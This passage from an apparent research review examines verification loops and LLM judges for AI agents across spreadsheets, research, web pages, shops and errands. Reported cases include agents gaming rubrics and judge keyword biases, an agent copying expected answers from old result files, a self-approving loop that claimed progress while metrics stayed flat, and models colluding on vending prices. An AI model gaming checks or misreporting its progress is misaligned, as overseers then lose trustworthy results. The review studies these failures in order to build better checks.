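The judge scored generously, but its scores separated good figures from bad ones. They were almost no guide to which drafts the attorney thought would withstand objections. The low correlation for claims is harder to interpret, because the two scores typically differed by only a third of a point, which suggests that neither grader's marks varied much between drafts. A single attorney is also a weak standard. Koike-Akino and colleagues don't report whether the attorney's scores rose from round to round,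 which is the result needed to assess the objection.

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) looked for the same effect in 984 scientific papers. A model reviewed each paper and then revised it in response, for ten rounds, and was instructed to make only cosmetic changes. The review score rose for 36 percent of the papers and fell for 22 percent. The scores were unstable even without edits, since reviewing the original papers again raised the score for 27 percent and lowered it for 28 percent. The edits therefore had a real but small effect. No human reviewers read the edited papers, some of which may have become clearer.

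Surprisingly, letting the model invent evidence didn't help more. The model mostly added detail about methods and rarely fabricated results, perhaps because of its safety training.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a clearer case from months of running loops that rewrite an agent's instructions. One agent looked for faulty clauses in contracts, and a judge model checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the loop revised the instructions so that the agent opened every explanation with standard wording full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses.

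Training a model against a rubric puts far more pressure on it to satisfy the criteria than a few revisions do. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports from earlier work that models in training learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their overall quality falls. One countermeasure it describes is to drop some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never trains against the same rubric twice. A revision loop could similarly keep a few criteria back for a final check.

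Rubric feedback can still help despite this objection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge chose up to three kinds of improvement from a list of eight and wrote advice, and a second model revised its answer once. A separate grader then scored the result. Scores on medical questions improved in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was itself a model, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own family, since advice from a Qwen model led to larger gains than advice from a smaller GPT-OSS model in every comparison.

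### Making the grader show its evidence

Defenders of rubric loops reply that many bad verdicts come from grading without the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't include this information. A judge model given only this careful-sounding answer found no problem with it in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

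Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho repeated the comparison on a large set of factual claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, but the worst judge with the sources beat the best one without them. In another test, giving the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim preserved 98 percent of its ability to find errors.

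They then put judges into a revision loop. The tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a compulsory keyword. On a set of 300 answers, the share of requirements met changed as follows:

| Feedback to the writer | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the answer | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| None, only an order to revise | 85.1% | 89.9% |
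| From a judge that also saw the instruction | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| An exact list of the unmet requirements | 85.1% | 93.1% |

The uninformed judge made the answers worse in every round. In a single round on a larger set, the writer fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when given the judge's feedback, but fixed 98 and broke 56 when simply told to revise. Of the 331, the judge had wrongly complained about 185. The writer broke the other 146 while editing something else.

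Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme test, since few real graders work without knowing the task. Kumar and colleagues also tried a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements, and its feedback did nearly as much harm. The informed judge's advantage depended on sampling it three times per round, which gave the 92.6 percent. Sampling it once gave 87.4 percent, which is worse than simply telling the model to revise. On arithmetic, one informed judge lowered accuracy slightly while another raised it. Judges seem to need access to the evidence to give useful feedback on such tasks, but access doesn't guarantee that the feedback will help.

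Showing a judge the sources lets it catch more errors. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, but the judge found slightly fewer real errors.

Nowicki and Bhat recommend requiring evidence before a pass, to keep graders from passing work that doesn't meet the criteria. The best measurement of this mistake comes from *OPD Before RL* (2026), where models trained on rubric scores had learned to assert that their answers were correct, and the judge rewarded them for it. A second grading that ignored bare assertions and required supporting text for each criterion lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.42. The stricter grader may have failed some good answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

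Splitting a judgment into separate checks also helps when the agent has a reliable document to check against. *RubricRefine* (2026) compared rubrics with free-form criticism for programs that call several tools in sequence, and rubrics gave better results with every model tested. But they made the results worse when the tools' documentation was wrong.

Better wording alone may not fix a judge. Wahi spent several rounds tightening the rubric of a judge that scored code quality, and agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3 to 42.6 percent. Wahi then kept the criteria the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9 percent. The test had only 54 items, so the last gain was five more matches, and a model had supplied most of the reference scores.

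A grader can most easily be required to quote evidence when the document contains what it needs to judge a criterion, such as the price per kilowatt in a charging brief. Nothing in a patent draft shows how an examiner will respond, and Rajasekaran's criterion of originality requires comparison with designs outside the document. For such criteria, the person who wrote the rubric still has to read some of the work the grader accepted, much as Rajasekaran read his evaluator's logs.

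Wahi found a simple way to decide when to audit an agent's results. In a set of 47 contract cases, one answer key mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Some agents still scored 47 out of 47, a sign that something was wrong. They had copied the expected answers from old result files. Without access to those files, the agent scored 68.1 percent. Wahi now deliberately includes a case with a wrong answer key in each set, so that a perfect score stops the loop and starts an audit.

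## One system on spreadsheets, false premises and research questions

Leni, an AI business analyst for property and investment firms, uses one loop design to edit spreadsheets, answer expert questions that may rest on an invented premise, and research questions on the web. Leni's founder, Dastidar, describes the same four stages for all three kinds of work: execute, observe, compare and correct. In March and April 2026, he ran the version that customers use on a public benchmark for each kind, without adjusting its prompts or harness for the benchmarks.

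### Three sources of truth

For spreadsheets, the source of truth is a calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the workbook through openpyxl, a library that can write formulas but can't calculate them, so the model doesn't get their results. The harness then recalculates the saved file in LibreOffice, a free office suite, and reads the values back. A small model called Leni-Cell-S compares these values with what the user asked for. If it flags a discrepancy, Opus makes a targeted fix and the harness recalculates, for at most two rounds.

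*An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) describes an error that appears only when a program runs the formula. A counter in cell B323 was supposed to add one to the highest number above it, but its formula covered rows 7 to 377, so the cell was part of its own calculation.

Leni can't use recalculation to check a question about an accounting method that doesn't exist. Instead, it splits the question into separate claims before answering, and another small model, Leni-Triage-S, labels each one as valid, plausible but unrecognisable, or real but misapplied. If a claim looks invented, the main model explains why and suggests the real concept the user probably meant. This check uses no outside information. It relies on Dastidar's observation that models often partly detect a false premise, mention it in a caveat and answer anyway.

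For research questions, the source of truth is a plan. A planner model divides the question into steps and gives each to another model, which returns a value, its source, a confidence flag and the type of any error. The planner compares each result with the original question before continuing. It changed the plan on about 38 percent of tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

The same four stage names cover a check after the work, a check before the answer and a check between steps. The premise check barely qualifies as a goal-verification loop, because the agent examines the question and has no draft to revise. The company had also trained four small models for these jobs, using three years of customers' tasks and the customers' verdicts on the results. The harness could run unchanged on three benchmarks because its builders had already made a checker for each kind of work. It is a shared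 design but not a general loop in the strict sense.

### What recalculation added

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model alone | Leni | Added by the check itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | 400 | 80.25% | 91.25% | 1.5 points |
| BullshitBench v2, with Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 91% | 98% | Not measured separately |
| BullshitBench v2, with Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87% | 97% | Not measured separately |
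| GAIA | 165 | about 60% | 75.2% | about 1 point |

SpreadsheetBench Verified takes its tasks from Excel forums, and a workbook passes only if every cell in the answer area matches an expert's version. The 80.25 percent score comes from the public leaderboard, where Opus 4.6 ran with a three-line prompt. Dastidar didn't rerun that test in his own harness, so the 11-point difference includes the effect of better tools, longer prompts and extra passes.

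Most of the gain came before the recalculation loop. Leni's prompts and tools, which already included instructions for Opus to check its own work, raised the score to 89.75 percent. The loop added recalculation and a separate checker, which corrected six more tasks and raised the score by another 1.5 points.

The loop ran on 397 of the 400 tasks. The checker flagged eight workbooks, all of them wrong, and Opus repaired six. The checker passed the other 389, of which 32 were wrong. The catch rate was 8/40, or 0.20, and the fix rate was 6/8, or 0.75. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied caught about 61 percent of the errors in their first solutions, but Leni's agent had presumably corrected its easier mistakes before the loop began. A pass added little information, because about 89.9 percent of the workbooks were right before the check, compared with 91.8 percent of those that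 passed. At the same fix rate, a checker that caught all 40 errors would have led to 30 repairs.

Dastidar hasn't yet classified the 32 missed errors. Some may be formulas that calculate correctly but don't compute what the user asked for, which recalculation alone can't reveal. He also reports that 26 tasks entered a second round after the agent changed its output. That is hard to reconcile with only eight flags, so the counts may not include everything the loop did.

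Recalculation can also be wrong. Sigurðarson's company, GRID, which sells a competing spreadsheet engine, tested LibreOffice on more than 100,000 deliberately difficult cases and found that it agreed with Excel on 87.4 percent of them. One of GRID's examples is an ordinary table with the years 2025 and 2026 as headings. If an agent makes this table, openpyxl stores the years as numbers. LibreOffice opens the file normally, but Excel reports a problem with its contents.

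GRID's own agent also scored 91.25 percent, using a different engine and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT for Work, another vendor, reports 92.5 percent in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* and calls 19 of its 30 failures debatable. When GRID ran an unchanged agent five times on 100 tasks, 12 tasks switched between passing and failing. Differences of a point or two between these products are therefore mostly luck. This variation affects Leni's six rescues less, because the loop made them within a single run.

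Some evidence favors building recalculation into the harness instead of leaving it to the agent. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examined agents that built financial models and found signs of recalculation in only 41 percent of completed runs. Agents that recalculated in fewer than half of their runs failed a balance-sheet check on 32.2 percent of tasks, compared with 22.6 percent for the others. The agents that recalculated more often may also have been better modellers, which could explain some of the gap. One agent tried to recalculate, but each attempt began with a command that shut down the attempt itself. The agent attributed the failures to the software three times before it removed the command.

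### Rejecting a question without rejecting them all

BullshitBench has 100 professional-sounding questions about invented or misapplied ideas, and three judge models score how clearly each answer rejects the premise. The gain with Sonnet is seven questions. The baseline scores may also come from different judges. Dastidar lists GPT-4o, a Gemini model and a Claude model, while Steel, which publishes a list of agent benchmarks, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

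Ashita Orbis argues in *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, that it rewards outright refusal as well as detection. Leni's check is designed to turn a buried caveat into a refusal, so some of the gain may come from a change of style rather than better detection. A clear refusal is still more useful than a buried caveat to a user about to act on the answer.

A system that rejected every question would get a perfect score, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the result. Dastidar gave Leni 100 difficult but legitimate questions from a set called DRACO, and Leni rejected none. This suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3.6 percent on such questions, though none was designed to sound suspicious. Leni (2026) had advertised DRACO as an independent benchmark, but Dastidar calls it internal.

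Telling a model to look for false premises doesn't necessarily enable it to recognise them. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tried this with a small model on real questions from Reddit. The model challenged sound and false premises alike, disputing 57 percent of the sound ones. Its challenges became much more precise when a classifier trained on the model's internal activity decided which questions to challenge. This supports Leni's decision to train a premise checker, although Wagner's models are much weaker than those that write Leni's answers.

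### Planning, checking and a corrected score

Leni originally announced a GAIA score of 77.6 percent. While preparing the paper, Dastidar regraded all 803 stored runs and found that the figure used the best of three attempts on the easiest questions. Counting one attempt per question gives 75.2 percent. The answers to these questions are public, and in seven of the runs counted as correct, the system had come across the address of a page known to contain GAIA material. Treating all seven as failures lowers the score to 70.9 percent.

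The correction also reduced the apparent value of checking. Dupple's *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026*, a promotional article, attributed 3.6 points to checking each step and said the system used no fine-tuning. The paper lowers that figure to about one point and describes the four trained models. It attributes about ten points to separating the planner from the models that carry out the steps, and four to choosing a suitable model for each step. These are rough internal estimates. The starting figure of 60 percent comes from one run in a minimal harness and may be low, since the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's generalist agent scored 64.8 percent with the older Opus 4.

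Separating planning from checking is also somewhat arbitrary here, because Leni's planner changes course after inspecting a result. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) separated them more cleanly in simulated customer service for a shop. Giving agents a written plan for the task raised their success rate by 7.17 points compared with giving them the same number of shuffled words from the shop's policy. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 13.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

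They also had the agent's own model review the end of the conversation and accept or reject the result. This reduced the false acceptance rate from 57 to 21 percent, but it also rejected 17 percent of correct results. The review couldn't raise the success rate, because the agent had no chance to fix its mistakes. A run might also have issued a refund before it was rejected. A similar check inside a loop could do more, provided the agent could undo its mistakes.

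The timing of the check may matter too. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to improve existing harnesses. During development, checkers that reviewed every finished answer broke nine correct answers and fixed five wrong ones on one memory benchmark, and broke six and fixed two on another. The search discarded these checkers. Most of the checks it kept compared an intermediate result with recorded evidence before the agent relied on that result, much as Leni's planner does. The counts are small, and the tasks weren't office work.

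### The same checking procedure on five office benchmarks

The best independent evidence on mixed office work comes from *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested one checking procedure on five benchmarks. These include legal and banking questions, business spreadsheets, code changes and tasks from 35 white-collar occupations. The same model did the work and checked it, but it started the check in a new context. During the check, it could open the source files but not the grading criteria.

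The procedure starts with ten separate attempts at a task. Suppose the task asks for a company's revenue, and some attempts give 100 million dollars while others give 120 million. One copy of the model investigates the disagreement and finds that the lower figure comes from a draft that the final report replaced. A second copy checks what all the attempts agree on and finds that the currency should be euros. A third reads the findings of both, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

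| Average score on the five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Ten attempts merged without opening the sources | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| An ordinary agent that checks the sources, then picks and edits an attempt | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without its written skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The skills in the last two rows are eighteen sets of instructions, mostly written for particular kinds of file or answer. The skill for challenging a workbook, for example, has the checker look for blank cells beside labels and for numbers on the wrong scale. About two thirds of the total gain remained without any of these skills. This is good evidence that a checker can help with varied office work without being tailored to each kind.

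The division into three roles seems less important. Without the skills, the three-role system beat the ordinary checking agent by only 0.6 and 0.7 points. Most of the general gain seems to come from having several attempts to choose from, access to the sources and permission to edit. Comparing ten attempts with one also favours the method, since the extra attempts cost money. VeriHarness corrects its work only once, so the results support checking and revising but don't show that further rounds would help.

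The full procedure improved the score on every benchmark with both models, by 4.2 to 11.7 points. Some scores remained low, such as Opus's 34.3 percent on SpreadsheetBench 2, which tests whole business workflows instead of single forum questions.

VeriHarness has trouble when every attempt makes the same mistake. On the legal, banking and consulting tasks, 34 percent of the values that all ten of Opus's attempts agreed on were wrong. Choosing among the attempts gained 6.1 points when their answers differed, but only 0.6 when they were the same. A copy of the model checked the shared values for errors, but in about 70 percent of the cases where it upheld a wrong value, it had verified a correct earlier figure and missed the error in a later step. A written skill can direct it to that step, but only if someone already knows that errors tend to occur there.

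### Whether the checker should be another model

Dastidar's most important claim is that a loop works because its checker is independent of the model that did the work. When he replaced Leni-Cell-S with the Opus model that had written the workbooks, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. A similar replacement on BullshitBench lowered the score by four or five points.

These were single runs. If each spreadsheet run contained about 40 wrong workbooks, a gap as large as six to two would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The replacement also removed both the checker's special training and its independence. Dastidar acknowledges that he still needs to test a strong general model from another company, which would separate the effect of training from that of independence. VeriHarness shows that a model can usefully check its own work if it starts in a new context with access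 to evidence.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, compared the options more directly, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.6 in a new session | 28.6% |
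| Opus 4.6 in the session that wrote the work | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 21.7% |

Only the last of these differs significantly from Opus in a new session. A stronger reason to use another model is that it finds different errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two by Opus found 42.7 percent. The pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song used an automatic matcher to determine which errors each review had found, and didn't check its accuracy by hand.

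A model can also be biased towards accepting its own mistakes when it checks them in a new session. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

The best reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. In Song's experiment, Opus in a new session scored highest on code, at 40.7 percent. On the tutorials, every reviewer from another company, even the lightweight Gemini model that had done poorly overall, beat every version of Opus. Song didn't test these differences for significance. If they are real, a general loop would need more than one reviewer or a way to choose the best one for each task.

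## A website whose success shows only in its visitors

A careful enough reviewer could find Song's planted errors by reading the work, but nobody can tell from a web page's files how many people will sign up. In July 2026, Park and Choi tested what happens when a loop has to improve a sign-up page.

They had seen a loop fail at a similar job. For six weeks, an agent ran a consumer web service and judged its own progress. It approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The loop rewarded new analysis, so even an analysis of why nothing was improving could count as progress. One uncontrolled case can't establish the cause, so they built an experiment.

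### One agent and three checkers

The agent could edit a landing page, its marketing copy and the steps of the signup process, and had to get as many signups as possible. The visitors were simulated. The simulator measured whether the page had a clear signup button, how much data the page contained, how many steps signing up took, and how long the copy was. It used a formula to turn these measurements into a probability of signing up, which it applied to the same group of imaginary visitors every time.

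Park and Choi ran the simulator on a network that the agent couldn't reach. Before each run, they placed a secret text on the simulator's side and confirmed that the agent couldn't access it. The text never appeared in anything the agent wrote.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a checker accepted or rejected it. The harness undid rejected changes, as in autoresearch. Only the checker and its feedback differed between conditions:

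- *The agent's own claim*: the harness accepted any real edit that came with a reason.
- *A strong judge model*: a model stronger than the agent read the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decoration that makes a page heavier.
- *Measured signups*: the harness accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

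Each of the three checkers was used in three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups did not rise in 56 percent of them.

| | Own claim | Strong judge | Measured signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvements accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Other changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Accepted changes that were regressions | 56% | 44% | 0% |
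| Best signups reached (average) | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end (average) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The starting page averaged 33.3 signups. The zeros in the last column follow from the acceptance rule, as Park and Choi point out, so the findings are in the other two columns.

In one run of the self-approving loop, the agent removed two needless steps, rewrote the page around a clear button, and then removed a verification step. Signups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a named testimonial, each of which lowered signups, and the run ended at 91. Across the three runs, the self-approving loop finished 19 percent below its best state.

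### What the judge couldn't find in the files

The judge was stricter, but it still accepted harmful changes and rejected useful ones. It accepted nine of the 18 changes it reviewed, and four of those nine lowered signups. Of the nine it rejected, three were real improvements, or 38 percent of all the improvements it reviewed. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, which lowered signups by 23 because it made the page heavier. It rejected two rewrites after flagging some links as broken, and these would have gained 15 and 16 signups.

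The judge's catch rate of 60 percent is close to that of Luo and colleagues' terminal agents, but its false-alarm rate of 38 percent is nearly four times theirs. Eighteen decisions are too few to show that the judge did better than chance. Someone who accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would let through four or fewer regressions about a third of the time.

For a control task, Park and Choi replaced the signup target with five requirements that anyone could check in the files: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of copy. The same judge made no false acceptances. In an earlier version of the control, 17 percent of its acceptances were false, but that version cut the files short and didn't show the judge the exact changes. The agent's own claim was still useless, since half the changes it passed achieved nothing.

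Park and Choi conclude that what a checker can see matters more than how clever it is. On the signup task, the judge could work out the page's size and the copy's length, but nothing it read showed how much either affected signups.

They also tried withholding the figures from the agent. When the measured checker returned only "accept" or "reject", the runs ended at 110.0 signups on average, compared with 113.0 when it also returned the numbers. Individual runs varied by far more than this difference. The checker was still comparing exact signup counts, so the result doesn't necessarily count against the earlier argument for granular metrics. Most of the benefit apparently came from undoing bad changes, which the harness could do without telling the agent the score.

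### Whether the judge had a fair chance

Park and Choi chose the simulator's formula, which gave no credit for testimonials or customer praise. Adding them could only do harm, by making the page longer and heavier. A judge with ordinary marketing knowledge was likely to misjudge these additions, and would have scored better under a different formula. They accept that the size of the gap depends on their formula, but defend the gap's direction by citing research on online experiments, where by some reports about two thirds of ideas experts find plausible fail to help.

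The formula also counts every signup equally. When the agent removed the email verification step, the judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified signups. Many owners would agree, but signups rose by 7, so the rejection was counted as an error. Langfuse's score had the same weakness.

The study is a pilot with one agent and one strong judge. Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false acceptance after drafting their plan. The draft definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and all three checkers score zero under it. The new definition is more sensible because it counts changes that do harm, and they report both.

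Tests on real web pages are a better guide to whether judges fail outside the simulator. In an A/B test, a site randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares the results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick the winners of 330 such tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the real results was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the tests with a statistically clear winner, it was 0.11, which can't be distinguished from chance. A more expensive model did no better, and neither did fifteen human experts. This supports Park and Choi's view that a cleverer judge is not enough.

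Asking the judge repeatedly wouldn't solve the problem either. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes was equivalent to about two independent votes. A second panel agreed with all 31 of the first panel's unanimous verdicts, but on a small set of new tests the first panel's unanimous verdicts were no better than chance.

The best opposing evidence comes from the same company, Squoosh, which develops software that simulates shoppers. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on records of how people browse and had it simulate 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. The model correctly predicted whether the new version would win, lose or show no conclusive difference in 84 percent of 318 past tests. Three general models scored 51 to 62 percent, and always predicting a win would have scored 43 percent.

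If that result holds up, a checker that had learned from the behaviour of earlier visitors could judge page changes without waiting for new ones. But the tests are private, and Pasula and colleagues don't know how many of the sites also appear in their training data. Even their general models did much better than Dooskin's judge, so the results of these tests may be easier to predict.

### Waiting for enough visitors

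Park and Choi's simulator returned an exact answer at once. Real visitors arrive slowly and behave unpredictably. Suppose 5.0 percent of visitors sign up, and a change would raise this to 5.5 percent. The number of visitors needed for each version is about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* is 0.050 and *p₂* is 0.055. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.84 × 0.0995 / 0.000025, or about 31,200 visitors per version. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need two months for one test. Six cycles, the length of one of Park and Choi's runs, would take a year.

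A loop could run each test for only a day and accept any change with more signups. With 500 visitors per version, it would keep this improvement only 61 percent of the time and an equally large decline 33 percent of the time. That is hardly better than the strong judge, which accepted 63 percent of improvements and 40 percent of the rest. Large effects are much easier to detect. A test would need only about 430 visitors per version to detect a change that doubled the signup rate from 5 to 10 percent, and some of the agent's first changes to the simulated page were that large.

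Noise is a problem even for very large companies. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, studied 67 past tests of marketing material at Amazon. They estimate that if Amazon ran the same test twice, the two results would agree only 69 percent of the time on whether the change helped or hurt. They also had a general model simulate real customers. It matched the direction of the recorded result in 70 percent of tests, compared with 57 percent for always predicting an improvement. They see no clear evidence that the simulated customers could tell good changes from bad ones.

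Signups also depend on holidays, advertising and competitors' prices. If a loop compares this week with last week, it can attribute the effect of a sale to a page edit. Randomly splitting visitors between the old and new pages during the same period removes most of this problem. Technical faults need separate treatment. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) recommends recording no score when the system under test is unhealthy, because missing data or old code can look like a failed change.

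Companies with enough traffic combine a quick estimate with a slow measurement. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents used at YouTube. One tested ideas for ranking videos against recorded data, and the other chose the best for live experiments. On the main part of the site tested, four of seven changes produced statistically clear gains of 0.05 or 0.06 percent in the YouTube-wide metric. For comparison, detecting a relative gain of 0.1 percent in the signup example would take about 300 million visitors per version.

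The same two-agent design then improved a second part of YouTube, with different data and a different model. This is some of the better evidence that one loop can work on different tasks. However, both tasks were video ranking, and engineers still supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the final results.

The quick estimate can be badly wrong. In *Let the Agent Steer*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let an agent adjust how the shopping company Shopee ranks products on its site. Over seven rounds, the gain in sales estimated from past data rose from 18 to 42 percent, while the real change ranged from −3.6 to +9.2 percent. Their system therefore uses each live result to correct the next estimate. Each round had only about three and a half hours of live traffic, so some of the variation was probably noise. In a second country, a seven-day test showed a 4.15 percent gain in sales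 per user before they rolled the change out fully.

### Agents in charge of a shop

A shop is harder in another way, because its owner can't undo a bad purchase or a broken promise the way a harness restores a file. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office that Claude ran with the safety company Andon Labs. It lost money at first. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools together, so it can't tell exactly which changes helped, but it gives much of the credit to a rule that the agent had to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

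Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and required its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. It had sales figures and targets, so access to outside results doesn't guarantee good decisions. When the Wall Street Journal's reporters tested a similar shop in their newsroom, it ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and according to Futurism these purchases ruined the shop.

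Simulated businesses allow fairer comparisons. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 and notes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of this. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though this figure is hard to compare with the $63,000 because the machines were competing. The models also coordinated their prices, which a check of the final balance alone would not penalize. GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested.

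*AutoVend* (October 2026) gives agents a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for managing stock. The final score in benchmarks like these is exact, but it combines a very large number of decisions and doesn't show which order or price was the mistake.

Andon Labs has since opened a physical shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). An early account, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, put revenue at only $2,000. One of the founders said that Luna could do each task but might lack something more strategic. None of these shops was compared with one where the same agent worked without outside checks, so they provide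 little evidence of how much a loop contributes.

People can notice some errors without sales figures. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of a café whose agent ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

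## Personal errands and false reports of success

The staff of the Stockholm café were in the kitchen and could object to the eggs. But someone who asks an agent to arrange a dinner may not discover a mistake until the guests arrive.

Suppose the request is to book a table for six on Saturday evening and invite the other five. A program can check the date, the party size and whether the restaurant's system holds a reservation with a confirmation number, but not whether the host would rather eat at 5:30 or move to Friday if 7:30 is full. It also can't account for a guest's difficulty with stairs if nobody has written that down. The agent may not be able to undo paying a non-refundable deposit or sending the invitations.

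The agent can work out some of what the host leaves unsaid. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple and Ohio State University for phone agents, separates details that an agent can find in a user's history from details that only the user can supply. If the user asks to book their usual restaurant for tomorrow, the agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

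### Checking before the payment

Karpathy's agent could run hundreds of useless experiments without much harm because each one used few resources and the loop could undo it. The same method would be a bad way to book restaurants. If an agent gets 80 percent of bookings right and a perfect check rejects the rest, it needs an average of 1.25 attempts per dinner. If each wrong booking forfeits a $120 deposit, the agent loses an average of $30 per dinner. It also can't take back an invitation it has sent and can only send a correction.

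The loop can revise a draft order as often as needed, provided the last check comes before payment. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) includes simulated booking sites that allow this, with one action to create an order for review and another to make it binding. Some risk remains, since another customer may take the table before the order is confirmed.

At the binding step, the host loses the deposit if the check misses an error, but only has to answer a question if it raises a false alarm. The check should therefore have a high catch rate, even if that means more false alarms. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, similarly counts cancelling or rebooking without confirmation as a fault when the user's request is ambiguous.

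### Grading by the final state

Two families of benchmarks grade errands by what the agent changed. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), to pass, the agent must leave the company's database identical to the one correct outcome, and its replies must contain the information the customer needed. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds phone support, where the simulated customer can act too. For example, the customer's phone might start in airplane mode. The agent has to talk the customer through turning airplane mode off, and a program then checks whether the phone has service.

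AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. Its tests compare the databases before and after the agent's work (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, *AppWorld-UL*, 2026). An agent can reach the goal by different routes, but it must make every expected change and no others, so one that bought the wrong shirt before buying the right one would fail. Agents in AppWorld spend no real money and send no real email (*Position*, 2026), so a failed attempt wastes only computing.

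These checks don't rely on the agent's account of its work, but someone has to know the correct outcome and write the test in advance. Chen and colleagues spent about six hours on each change they made to AppWorld's tasks, which is more time than anyone would spend preparing a test for a single errand like arranging a dinner.

### Agents that report success after failing

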